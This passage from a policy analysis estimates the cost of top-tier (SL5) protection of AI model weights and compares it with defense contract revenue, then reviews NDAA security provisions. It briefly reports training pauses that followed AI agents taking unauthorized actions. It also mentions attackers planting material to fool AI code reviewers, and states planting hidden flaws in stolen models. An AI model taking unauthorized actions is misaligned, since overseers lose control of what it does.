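The estimate applies most directly to building an SL5 campus. US data centers take about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips. If the extra protection added a year, and the loss grew in proportion to the size of the site, a one-gigawatt campus would lose about $5.5 billion in value. That is close to the protection's upfront cost of $6.5 billion in the middle case. The lab could reduce the loss by opening the campus for ordinary work first, but builders should install much of the shielding during construction.

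The estimate is a worse guide to the cost of a late model than to the cost of a late data center. An unfinished data center earns nothing, but a lab that postpones a training run can use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, which lowers the cost of the delay. However, a data center that opens late can still run for its full life, while a model may lead the market for only a few months before a rival passes it, and a lab that releases it late may lose those months for good.

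Phillips-Robins and colleagues also point out that developers who get computing power sooner can build stronger models, which attract customers and help build the next generation of models. Their financial model covers the data center's own costs and revenue, so the $550 million probably excludes this effect.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted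 the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend it if Anthropic's progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to work such as alignment. At the company's average personnel cost, 100 people cost about $128 million a year. Anthropic would have paid that anyway, but it gives up the research they would otherwise have done.

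Other recent delays had little to do with stolen weights. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models to improve its filters against misuse. Nolan (2026) reported earlier training pauses, several weeks long at Anthropic and two weeks at OpenAI, amid concerns about AI agents that had taken unauthorized actions. These pauses may have been expensive, but an estimate of the cost of weight security should not include them.

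It is hard to tell how late the finished model will be. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would set back dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, but thought this estimate was slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on their later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

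The table therefore covers delays of three days, three weeks and six weeks for a new model that would raise Anthropic's $81 billion run rate by 10, 25 or 50 percent. It assumes that the company would never recover the delayed sales and that its gross margin is 40 percent.

| Case | Delay to release | Yearly revenue the model would add | Revenue lost | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 days | $8 billion | $67 million | $27 million |
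| Middle | 3 weeks | $20 billion | $1.2 billion | $470 million |
| High | 6 weeks | $40 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.9 billion |

Anthropic probably found other uses for most of the chips, since its research was continuing and it had customers to serve. Any chips that stood idle would be a further cost. At Epoch AI's rate, six weeks of a one-gigawatt data center costs about $1 billion.

Even the high case would be too low if customers left for good. Losing 5 percent of its revenue to a rival would cost Anthropic about $4 billion a year. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that holding back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, had "real commercial consequences". A six-week delay may also matter more than it used to, since Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as it did in 2025, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly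 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the essay contained other news, but it does not suggest that investors expected a loss of many billions.

Amodei did not separate the time needed for security from the time needed for alignment. Splitting the middle case equally would attribute about $235 million of lost gross profit to security, but an equal split is arbitrary. If the alignment work needed six weeks anyway, the security work may have added no delay. Six weeks is also far too short to build an SL5 facility, so the case shows the cost of one security improvement, not of top-tier protection.

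A rule that kept new models away from researchers could delay research more than one late training run would. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They used a forecasting model from Lifland's organization, so their result is not independent evidence. The total delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies to every new model. Slow approval for bringing new models into an isolated research network could add up in the same way.

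### Better design and AI security tools

Good design could remove much of the burden. Brundage points out that almost no use of a model, even by a lab's own researchers, requires direct access to the weights. Researchers can query a model, and even fine-tune it, through an interface that hides the weights, as customers already do. Similarly, billions of people depend on the most important private keys behind secure websites, but almost nobody has direct access to them. Weights are harder to isolate than keys because they change constantly during training and thousands of chips need them at once.

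Thiergart and colleagues use the same idea in their draft. Outside the Weight Enclaves, researchers could try out code that nobody had fully reviewed, and AI models could write and run experiments in confined environments. Researchers could also connect from secure offices in cities instead of moving to the desert. As AI does more of the research inside the network, fewer people may need to enter the protected areas.

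Labs could also share the cost of developing better tools. Brundage suggests that governments and philanthropists pay for openly available designs for secure interfaces, which several companies could adapt. Some security tools save time, such as single sign-on, which lets employees log in once to use many services.

AI is already helping to find security flaws. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. By November 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model had found an 18-year-old flaw in the firmware that most servers run on, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026).

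Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). This reduces the number of suppliers an attacker could exploit, and AI coding tools should make such a large rewrite more practical.

But the firmware flaw may take months to fix. Since Google also found it, an attacker with a similar model might have too. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers could plant material designed to fool AI systems that review code. People would probably still have to check the code closest to the weights, which is where delays would hurt researchers most.

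There is no good evidence yet of how much time these improvements would save, but even partial success would be valuable. If they cut a 10 percent slowdown to 2 percent, a lab would be about three weeks behind instead of sixteen after three years.

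## The comparison: what contract money would cover

If the Defense Department spent the full $200 million ceiling on one lab over two years, the lab would receive $100 million a year. An SL5 campus would add about $1.5 billion a year to the lab's costs, so the contract would cover 7 percent of that added cost, and only if the lab spent every dollar on security. The roughly $2 million that the department visibly committed to each lab would cover 0.07 percent. For a lab that the military relies on, a better estimate counts all its defense sales and subtracts the cost of the work, which leaves enough to cover about 4 percent.

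### Coverage for one lab

The table divides a single lab's yearly contract money by its yearly security cost. The 2025 agreements run for two years, so half of each agreement's value counts toward each year. The yearly costs are the middle estimates: $90 million for a small inference site, $765 million for a lab-wide SL4 program and $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt SL5 campus. They include construction, spread over the life of the buildings and equipment.

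| Money for one lab | Per year | Inference site | SL4 program | SL5 campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded obligation under a 2025 agreement | $1 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 8% of the ceiling, the recent federal average | $8 million | 9% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Full ceiling | $100 million | 111% | 13% | 7% |
| Middle estimate of defense revenue | $150 million | 167% | 20% | 10% |
| Gross profit on $150 million, at a 40% margin | $60 million | 67% | 8% | 4% |
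| One-fifth of that gross profit | $12 million | 13% | 2% | 0.8% |
| High estimate of defense revenue | $500 million | 556% | 65% | 33% |
| Gross profit on $500 million, at a 40% margin | $200 million | 222% | 26% | 13% |

The fifth row is the most useful because it leaves out the cost of doing the work. Its $60 million, which is 40 percent of $150 million, equals 4 percent of $1.5 billion or 67 percent of $90 million. In the first row, $1,999,998 over two years is about $1 million a year, or 0.07 percent of $1.5 billion.

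SL5 could cost between $600 million and $3.2 billion a year, so the 4 percent estimate could be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent. Under the most favorable estimates, which are $500 million in revenue, a 70 percent margin and a $600 million cost, profit from the contracts would cover 58 percent of the cost. Even if the lab had no expenses on the military work, the $500 million would be $100 million less than SL5 costs.

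SL4 is closer to being affordable. The high revenue estimate gives $200 million in gross profit, which would cover the cheapest SL4 program, at $170 million a year, but only about a quarter of the middle one.

Contract money would also fall far short of the $6.5 billion in upfront spending. At $60 million a year, gross profit from mid-2025 to the end of 2029 would total $270 million, about 4 percent of that amount. A lender could supply the rest, but it would want assurance that the defense revenue would last, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives reason to doubt that.

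These costs don't include the effect of slower research. A 10 percent slowdown might, after two years, reduce the lab's gross profit by $1.6 billion a year. If it did, the $60 million would cover about 2 percent of these costs and the lost profit combined.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Comparing defense money with the price of a whole facility makes it look trivial. If the facility costs $20 billion, an illustrative figure at the low end of the "tens of billions" that Nevo proposed for full-scale SL5 sites, the four contract ceilings total $800 million, or 4 percent of the price. One recorded obligation of $2 million is 0.01 percent.

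Both percentages include ordinary chips and buildings in the cost of security, and both compare two years of contract money with the full price of equipment that lasts longer. At the rates Epoch AI uses to spread purchases over their useful lives, a $20 billion facility with the usual mix of construction and servers costs about $4.1 billion a year. The four contract ceilings total $400 million a year, or about 10 percent of that annual cost, which is more than double the share calculated without matching the periods.

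Counting only the added cost of a secure building and its equipment would appear to support the opposite conclusion. A 10 percent premium on a one-gigawatt site is $850 million a year, so $400 million in defense contracts would seem to pay for 47 percent of top-tier protection.

But the 47 percent figure holds only if OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI put all their revenue from the contracts into one site, which at most one of them would own, and the department spends the full $800 million allowed by the contract ceilings. Spending that much depends on the department's AI office exercising all its options on all four contracts, as Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out when the office announced the last three awards.

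Counting one company's contract ceiling instead of all four reduces coverage from 47 percent to 12 percent. Adding the extra security staff to the cost lowers it to 7 percent. Subtracting the cost of doing the military's work, at a 40 percent margin, leaves 2.7 percent. Replacing the ceiling with the recorded obligation leaves 0.03 percent. That last drop is proportionally the largest, so the gap between what the department announced and what it committed affects coverage more than any disagreement about the price of shielding or guards.

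### The break-even formula

A lab with yearly defense revenue *R* and gross margin *m* has *R* × *m* left after the direct cost of the work. If it spends a share *s* of that on security, the contracts cover a yearly security cost *C* when *R* × *m* × *s* equals *C*. The revenue the lab needs is therefore:

*R* = *C* / (*m* × *s*)

If a lab has a 50 percent gross margin and spends 20 percent of its gross profit on security, it spends 10 cents of each dollar of revenue on security. If security costs $1 billion a year, the lab needs $1 billion / (0.5 × 0.2), or $10 billion, in annual revenue to cover it. That is a fifth of OpenAI's total annualized revenue in late November 2026.

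| Yearly security cost | Gross margin | Share of gross profit spent on security | Defense revenue needed per year | Multiple of $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 20% | $10 billion | 67 |
| $1 billion | 70% | 50% | $2.9 billion | 19 |
| $1 billion | 50% | 100% | $2 billion | 13 |
| $1.5 billion (SL5, middle) | 40% | 20% | $18.8 billion | 125 |
| $1.5 billion (SL5, middle) | 40% | 100% | $3.75 billion | 25 |
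| $600 million (SL5, low) | 70% | 100% | $860 million | 6 |

The 20 percent share is an assumption, but it is not low compared with the 5 to 10 percent of employees that Anthropic expected would work on its ASL-3 standard. A 100 percent share is possible only if commercial customers cover the lab's other costs.

A 50 percent margin may be too high an estimate for government sales. The General Services Administration (GSA) attributes about $1.4 billion in savings to AI agreements that have given roughly 3.5 million federal employees more access to AI tools. That is about $400 per employee, and much of it is presumably revenue the suppliers gave up.

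A discount cuts profit by a larger percentage than it cuts the price. Suppose a lab normally earns a 50 percent margin, so work that sells for $100 costs $50 to deliver. If it sells the same work to the government at half price, as OpenAI has agreed to do for usage, its margin *m* is zero, and no amount of such sales would leave money for security. A lab with a 70 percent margin would still make $20 on a $50 sale, a margin of 40 percent.

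The department could fund SL5 far more cheaply by paying a lab specifically to protect its weights than by buying more of its AI. A direct payment of $1.5 billion a year would cover the middle SL5 estimate. Ordinary sales would have to reach $18.8 billion a year to cover the same amount, if the lab earned a 40 percent margin and spent 20 percent of that margin on security.

### Higher ceilings

The department could raise the ceilings, but that would help only if it spent the money. A lab with a 40 percent gross margin, putting all its gross profit from the contract into security, would need $3.75 billion a year in contract revenue to cover the cost of an SL5 campus, or $7.5 billion over a two-year agreement. Even if the department spent the full ceiling, the ceiling would have to be nearly 38 times the present one.

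If agencies committed 8 percent of a contract's ceiling, as they had under recent federal AI contracts, the ceiling would have to be about $94 billion to cover SL5. That is slightly more than the $91.8 billion potential value of all 1,743 contracts that Denford and colleagues counted. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing about whether a lab could afford SL5 from news that the department had raised the lab's ceiling to $1 billion or $2 billion.

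### Faster growth in military AI spending

Military spending on AI is growing fast enough to make this objection serious. The Intercept reports that the prototypes the labs built under the 2025 agreements became the basis of tools now running across the department's classified networks, so the first $2 million may be a poor guide to later orders.

The growth in the Brookings counts allows a rough projection of a lab's defense revenue. In the 20 months covered by the 2024 count, agencies committed about $400 million a year to new AI contracts. Over the next 30 months they committed about $2.9 billion a year, which means the annual rate was multiplying by roughly 2.5 each year. If a lab's defense revenue started at $150 million in 2026 and grew that fast, it would reach about $2.3 billion in 2029. The gross profit on that revenue, about $940 million, would cover the low SL5 estimate for that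 year and 63 percent of the middle one.

Growth could reverse the result by 2029 if SL5 turns out to be cheap and the lab spends nearly two-thirds of its defense profit on it. To pay for the middle case, revenue would have to grow 25-fold even if all the profit went to security, or 125-fold if 20 percent did.

In this projection, the revenue also arrives late, with more than half of the 2026 to 2029 total coming in 2029. Gross profit over the four years is about $1.5 billion, less than a quarter of what the lab would have to spend upfront.

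One lab's contract revenue is also unlikely to match the whole market's. The $2.9 billion a year went to every supplier of federal AI in the count, while the break-even figure of $3.75 billion is for a single lab. SiliconANGLE reported that the department's May 2026 agreements went to seven companies. If three labs each wanted to pay for a campus through contracts, they would need more than $11 billion a year in total. The count misses contracts that don't mention AI in their descriptions, so the true total is higher, but it would have to be several times higher to reach that amount.

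The department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included a much larger sum. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan called the AI Arsenal. MeriTalk, another government technology news site, reports $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal", and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* covers a single $4.2 billion budget line. These figures probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

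Most of the AI Arsenal money would pay for government-owned data centers and the chips to fill them. That spending would mainly benefit builders and Nvidia, and it would not be revenue for a frontier lab. A lab would need about a third of the program's budget to earn $10 billion a year from it.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $500 million for projects that automate work such as intelligence reporting and cyber operations, which is closer to what the labs sell. If one lab won all of it, the gross profit at a 40 percent margin would cover 13 percent of one year's cost of an SL5 campus.

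A direct order could change the result much sooner. Five percent of the $29.5 billion is almost $1.5 billion, enough for a year of SL5 protection in the middle case. The budget overview leaves room for this because the infrastructure money could support "specific contractor owned contractor operated capabilities", but it does not name any lab's training site as one of them.

The money may never arrive, though. The department requested at least part of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills with a simple majority. *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, November 19, 2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". Rogers thought a smaller bill might pass to fill the gap left by operations in Venezuela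 and Iran.

Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion in reconciliation requests, about a fifth, into the ordinary budget, with priority for missile defense, drones and munitions. If the AI Arsenal kept the same fraction of its funding, it would have roughly $5.8 billion, and one SL5 campus would cost a quarter of that every year.

### Several labs sharing one campus

If four labs split the $1.5 billion cost of a campus equally, each would pay $375 million a year. At a 40 percent margin, each would need about $940 million in defense revenue to cover its share, assuming all the profit went to security. In the cheapest SL5 case, the required revenue falls to $375 million per lab, below the high revenue estimate. Sharing could therefore reverse the result if SL5 were cheap and each lab earned more than twice the middle estimate of defense revenue.

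An equal split is too optimistic, because each lab would still need its own vetted researchers and people to monitor them. In the middle case, security staff cost $680 million and the facility costs $850 million. If the labs shared only the facility, each would pay about $210 million for it and $680 million for staff. That total of roughly $890 million is about 40 percent less than a lab would pay alone, and each lab would need $2.2 billion in defense revenue to cover it.

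Each lab would also get only a quarter of the computing power. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each Weight Enclave in a single facility, so a lab would have to fit its largest training run into about 250 megawatts or wait its turn to use the whole campus. Four labs that each needed a full gigawatt would have to buy protection for four gigawatts, and would save little besides design costs and the cost of some guards. A shared campus would give a foreign intelligence service one place to look for the weights of four companies.

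Nevo's proposal avoids some of these problems by having the government own the shared sites. The government would also own the AI Arsenal, and the department wants the Arsenal's data centers to follow the secure-room rules that underlie the draft SL5 standard. But the department plans to use them for government work. If it let labs train their commercial models there, taxpayers would pay for the protection directly, and the labs' contract revenue would hardly matter.

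### A small site only

Contract money could pay for a small secure site. Protecting a 10-megawatt inference site would cost about $90 million a year. A lab with a 40 percent margin could cover that with $225 million in defense revenue if it spent all the profit on the site. That is only 1.5 times the middle revenue estimate. The lab would need $100 million in revenue at the low cost estimate of $40 million, and $375 million at the high estimate of $150 million. If it spent only a fifth of the profit on the site, it would need $1.1 billion in revenue to cover the $90 million cost.

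If the lab also has to buy the site's computing, at another $85 million a year, the total rises to $175 million and the break-even revenue to about $440 million. Alternatively, the department might pay for the site as part of the service. One lab's full ceiling of $100 million a year would cover the $90 million for protection but not the computing, and the recorded obligation would cover about four days of protection a year.

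RAND recommends secure inference centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Nevo also suggests using small sites as emergency shelters for models found, after training, to be dangerous if stolen. Some military customers may want to buy only a site like this.

The lab's other copies would still be exposed. Deleting every copy outside the site would solve this if none had been stolen yet, but then the lab could not sell the model to ordinary customers. If the model would have added $20 billion a year to commercial revenue at a 40 percent gross margin, the lab would lose $8 billion a year in gross profit, almost 90 times the yearly cost of protecting the site.

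## Whether money is what holds top-tier protection back

Defense contracts would pay for only a small part of SL5, but lack of money is probably not the main reason the largest labs don't have it. Anthropic and Google could already afford the middle estimate of the cost. Ordinary defense income gives a lab no new reason to spend more on security, and some of what SL5 requires can't be bought. The case for funding security through procurement assumes the opposite on all three points.

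### What the labs can already afford

In the middle case, the $6.5 billion upfront cost of protecting an SL5 campus is 5 percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand by October 2026. The full yearly cost of $1.5 billion is about 2 percent of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate and 3 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion.

The labs plan to spend far more than this on computing. Anthropic has committed $637 billion to it, and could pay SpaceX alone about $1.5 billion every two weeks or so. In 2025, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round. The same year, it and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centers over four years.

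Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024. If money were the only obstacle, Google should have been the first of the four companies to reach SL5. But Nevo pointed out that Google's published plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties was to raise security to SL2. Google's actual security may well be higher than the plan required, but nothing public suggests it is near SL5.

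OpenAI and some other labs still run large losses, so the cash they hold is not necessarily available for security. Investors supplied it mainly for chips and research, and Anthropic's computing commitments are nearly five times its cash. A lab that raised less than it hoped might have to choose between a secure building and its next training run. That is a good reason to expect labs to resist the cost, but their losses come largely from decisions about how fast to grow. In the middle case, four years of SL5 would cost $6 billion, about 1 percent of what Anthropic has committed to computing, but for a smaller lab with $2 billion in annual revenue, the same protection would take three-quarters of that revenue.

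Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, gave a much higher estimate. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. If Anthropic spends roughly the $50 billion it is on course to earn in 2026, a third would be $17 billion a year, more than ten times the middle estimate.

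Ladish did not present the guess as well calibrated, and labs were much smaller then. The middle cost estimate would be a third of a $4.5 billion budget, so the guess may have been reasonable for a lab of that size. If the guess still holds, labs would struggle to afford SL5, but defense contracts would help even less, because the $60 million in gross profit from the middle revenue estimate would cover less than half a percent of $17 billion.

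### Why extra income may not buy extra security

Money is interchangeable within a company. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional lab, plans to spend $300 million of commercial revenue on security next year. It then earns $60 million in profit from a military contract and puts it all into security. If it also moves $60 million of commercial revenue from security to chips, its accounts will show that the military paid for a fifth of its security, but the total will still be $300 million. The contract improves security only if Larkspur spends more on security than it would have without the contract.

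A direct order can have the same problem. If the department pays Larkspur $90 million to protect an inference site that Larkspur was going to protect anyway, the lab has $90 million more to spend on other things. An order for SL5 is less likely to be wasted this way, because no lab seems ready to build it without help.

Extra income could help a lab that wanted better security but could not raise the money. The largest labs can raise it, and Nevo gives two reasons why they would not choose to spend it on security.

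A lab bears only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Brundage adds that the public may never find out about a theft, so the theft could harm national security without costing the company money or damaging its reputation.

As a made-up example, suppose the theft of Larkspur's weights would cost the company $5 billion and the rest of the country $50 billion, and SL5 would cut the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The protection is then worth $500 million a year to Larkspur and $5.5 billion to the country as a whole. If it costs $1.5 billion a year, Larkspur will not buy it, even though the country would come out $4 billion a year ahead.

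Another $60 million in defense profit does not change Larkspur's choice, because the protection would still cost $1.5 billion and be worth only $500 million to the company. A payment of just over $1 billion a year would change the choice, but only if Larkspur had to build the protection to receive it.

Nevo's other reason is that a lab is at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its rivals do not. In 2025, Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. A 10 percent slowdown would set a lab back about ten weeks over two years, which could be most of its lead. If every lab had to accept the same slowdown, none would lose ground, but a lab cannot make that happen by spending its own money.

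Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons", in which each company does what suits it and all of them end up worse off. Even if a few labs did everything they could, others probably would not, and a thief could target the weakest. Ladish expected commercial incentives to get labs to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. Labs in 2026 are at about SL3 with parts of SL4, which fits the prediction. This is not strong evidence, though, because labs that wanted SL5 but were still waiting for equipment could be at the same level.

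Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks shows that a company can make some sacrifices despite competition, but years of slower research would be much harder to accept.

### What a lab cannot buy

A lab could spend $1.5 billion a year and still not know whether it had reached SL5. Companies usually test their security by hiring people to attack it. In Ladish's view, state hackers are much better than even the best of these testers. They can also do things that would be illegal for a private firm, such as placing spies among the staff or threatening people.

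Nevo proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly attack exercises against strategically important AI systems. The agencies would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and an employee's login details to test whether the defenses would stop an insider. Labs would have to fix critical problems quickly. They could pay for those repairs themselves, but the testing would depend on the government because labs cannot hire these agencies.

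Governments also have information that labs need. Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to collect information specifically on threats to AI systems and report it to companies, both regularly and in emergencies. Key employees would need security clearances to read some of it. A lab that knew which supplier a foreign intelligence service was targeting could spend its security budget much better.

Background checks are harder, because hiring laws limit how far private employers can screen applicants. Nevo suggests changing employment law for the most sensitive AI jobs and cites as a precedent the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants. The US government also has technology for making hardware tamper-resistant that it has been reluctant to share. Nevo proposes that agencies license or release it to chipmakers.

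*AI Security Priorities* supports this view of what is missing. For the paper, more than 20 leaders and experts from government, industry and other fields ranked possible improvements by importance. They put a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first, and the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second. Neither depends mainly on a lab's budget. The list also includes things money could help develop, such as a tamper-proof module for storing weights. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and could profit from several of the recommendations. This is a reason for caution about the priority given to testing and audits, but Irregular has less to gain from a government deterrence strategy.

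Government involvement does not guarantee good security, even with a large budget. Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel agency, including detailed security clearance forms. The draft SL5 standard uses a similar questionnaire, so files on AI researchers' debts and relationships would also need protection. The thieves who took the F-35 plans broke into less secure companies in the supply chain and used that access to reach others. Ladish also notes that government pay limits make it hard to hire top engineers, and that most of the best defensive specialists work at technology companies. Ladish favors a partnership but worries about giving a government exclusive control of such powerful technology.

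A defense contract could help a lab get this kind of assistance. Thiergart and colleagues suggested classified contracts as one possible route to government vetting, and a $2 million contract might serve that purpose as well as a $200 million one.

### Security conditions in the 2026 defense act

Congress has already tried to use contracts to make AI companies improve their security. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets policy for the Defense Department. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the department to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it acquires. The components to protect include model weights, source code, training data and development methods.

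The department must then amend its purchasing rules, or take a similar step, to require contractors to follow the framework. The strictest requirements must cover the most capable AI systems and give them protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. Meeting those requirements would be demanding for a commercial lab, although Section 1513 does not use RAND's scale and many national security systems would probably fall short of SL5. Section 1513 covers companies that work under "a contract or other agreement", so it should apply to OTAs like those of 2025.

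Section 1513 does not specify who pays. It places the requirements on contractors and directs the department to identify "resource requirements and funding mechanisms" in its implementation plan. The department could offer reimbursement, accept higher prices, or expect the companies to absorb the cost. The NDAA "provides no actual appropriation" (Goss, *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*), so any new money would have to come from a separate law.

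The department's record on CMMC suggests that contractors would have to pay first and try to recover the cost through their prices. Section 1513 calls for the department to build on CMMC and other existing programs as far as feasible, and Mondaq's legal commentary on the section is titled *CMMC for AI*.

The effect of the rules depends heavily on which copies of the weights they cover. The section's definition covers all the components used to develop and deploy a system the department acquires. If the military's model has the same weights as the commercial one, that could arguably include every copy. But the section also says the rules should be "narrowly tailored", so the department could protect only the copy on military servers. The department must also weigh the security benefits against the cost of slowing AI development, so it could lawfully choose a security level well below SL5.

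Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. In July the department suspended the next phase of CMMC, and by early December there was no public sign that it had finished the framework or written it into its purchasing rules. The section is in force, but it does not yet appear to have changed what any lab must do.

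The 2025 awards came before all of this. But according to Mintz's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees' Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill with an AI security framework on July 9, 2025, five days before the department announced three of the four agreements. An early draft also included a separate public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. On outside involvement, Section 1513 only directs the department to seek help from industry and universities in developing the framework.

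### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The next NDAA may add to these rules, but its progress has been slow for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. A mid-October comparison of the two chambers' bills still used a Senate version that had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

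The committee's version of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has a section headed "Prototyping secure artificial intelligence data centers", which is the proposal closest to Nevo's idea of a pilot site. The bill also has a section on insider-threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The guidance would cost labs little, but they could ignore it when following it became expensive. Another section covers grants to help small businesses and new entrants pay for CMMC assessments. These grants would depart from the department's refusal to discuss subsidies, but the four labs are not small businesses, and a CMMC assessment costs very little compared with SL5.

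A subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also set up a framework for putting new AI models on the department's platforms quickly, so officials might have to balance stricter security against faster delivery. An amendment the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June called for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI from nation-states.

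In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that would require military AI contractors to report the theft of model weights, as well as credible evidence of an attempted theft or a serious weakness. The department would have to notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a report or discovering an incident itself.

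Mandatory reporting would address the problem Brundage describes, in which a company faces no consequences for a theft because nobody hears about it. It would also cost far less than a shielded campus. But labs could report only the thefts they detect. The reports would also go to officials under confidentiality rules, so they might have little effect on a lab's commercial reputation.

### Conditions or a publicly funded pilot

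Congress could also appropriate money for a secure AI site instead of waiting for labs to build one. Nevo proposes small pilot sites funded or run by the Defense Department or the Department of Energy. These sites would serve government users while engineers tested individual SL5 components and trained staff. Companies and agencies could then share what they learned.

A pilot would be affordable by defense standards. A 10-megawatt inference site would cost about $175 million a year, including its computing. The $792 million of the 2025 ceilings that the department has not visibly committed would pay for the site for about four and a half years. Congress did not set that money aside for the labs, so it cannot be redirected, but the comparison shows how small the pilot's cost is. The Senate Armed Services Committee's section on prototypes could authorize something similar, but Congress would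 still have to appropriate the money. The Senate's defense spending bill was a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

| | Security conditions on contracts | Publicly funded pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays at first | The lab, unless the contract says otherwise | The government |
| What it protects | The military's copy, or possibly every copy | Only models kept at the site |
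| Effect on competition | Equal for labs that sell to the military | Little, if the labs share the results |
| Missing technology | Labs cannot comply until it exists | The pilot can help develop it |
| Main weakness | Labs can refuse the contract | Commercial weights stay exposed |

Contract conditions would do more than a pilot to change how a lab runs its business, but they would work best after a pilot had shown what is possible. If the department demanded SL5 now, no lab could comply, because the necessary chips do not exist and nobody has tested a complete design. Once a pilot had produced a working design, officials could put specific requirements in later contracts and estimate their cost.

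Contracts could also encourage chipmakers to develop more secure chips. Brundage suggests that the government promise to consider in future contract awards whether a product has confidential computing, meaning hardware features that protect data and model weights while a chip is using them. Tax credits or other incentives could help chipmakers produce those features sooner. The military is a small customer for chips compared with the labs, so the promise would have more effect if it also influenced what the labs bought.

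### When a lab can refuse

A condition works only if the lab wants the contract enough to accept it. If a lab earns yearly defense revenue *R* at gross margin *m*, and the protection and other advantages of the contract are worth *B* to it, the lab should accept an added security cost *C* only when:

*R* × *m* + *B* ≥ *C*

For Larkspur, suppose *R* is $150 million, *m* is 40 percent, and *B*, the value of SL5 to the lab, is $500 million. The left side is then $560 million, so Larkspur would refuse a contract that required $1.5 billion of protection. It would refuse even in the cheapest SL5 case, which costs $600 million.

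Larkspur could ask for a higher price instead. To recover the full $1.5 billion, it would have to charge $1.65 billion a year for work that used to cost the department $150 million. The department would then be paying for SL5 anyway, through a price that made Larkspur's AI look far too expensive.

Anthropic has already risked defense revenue over terms it disliked, although those terms concerned how the military could use its models. If all the leading labs refused a security condition, the department would have to drop it or use weaker models. Officials would have an easy reason to drop it, because section 1513 requires considering the downsides of slowing AI.

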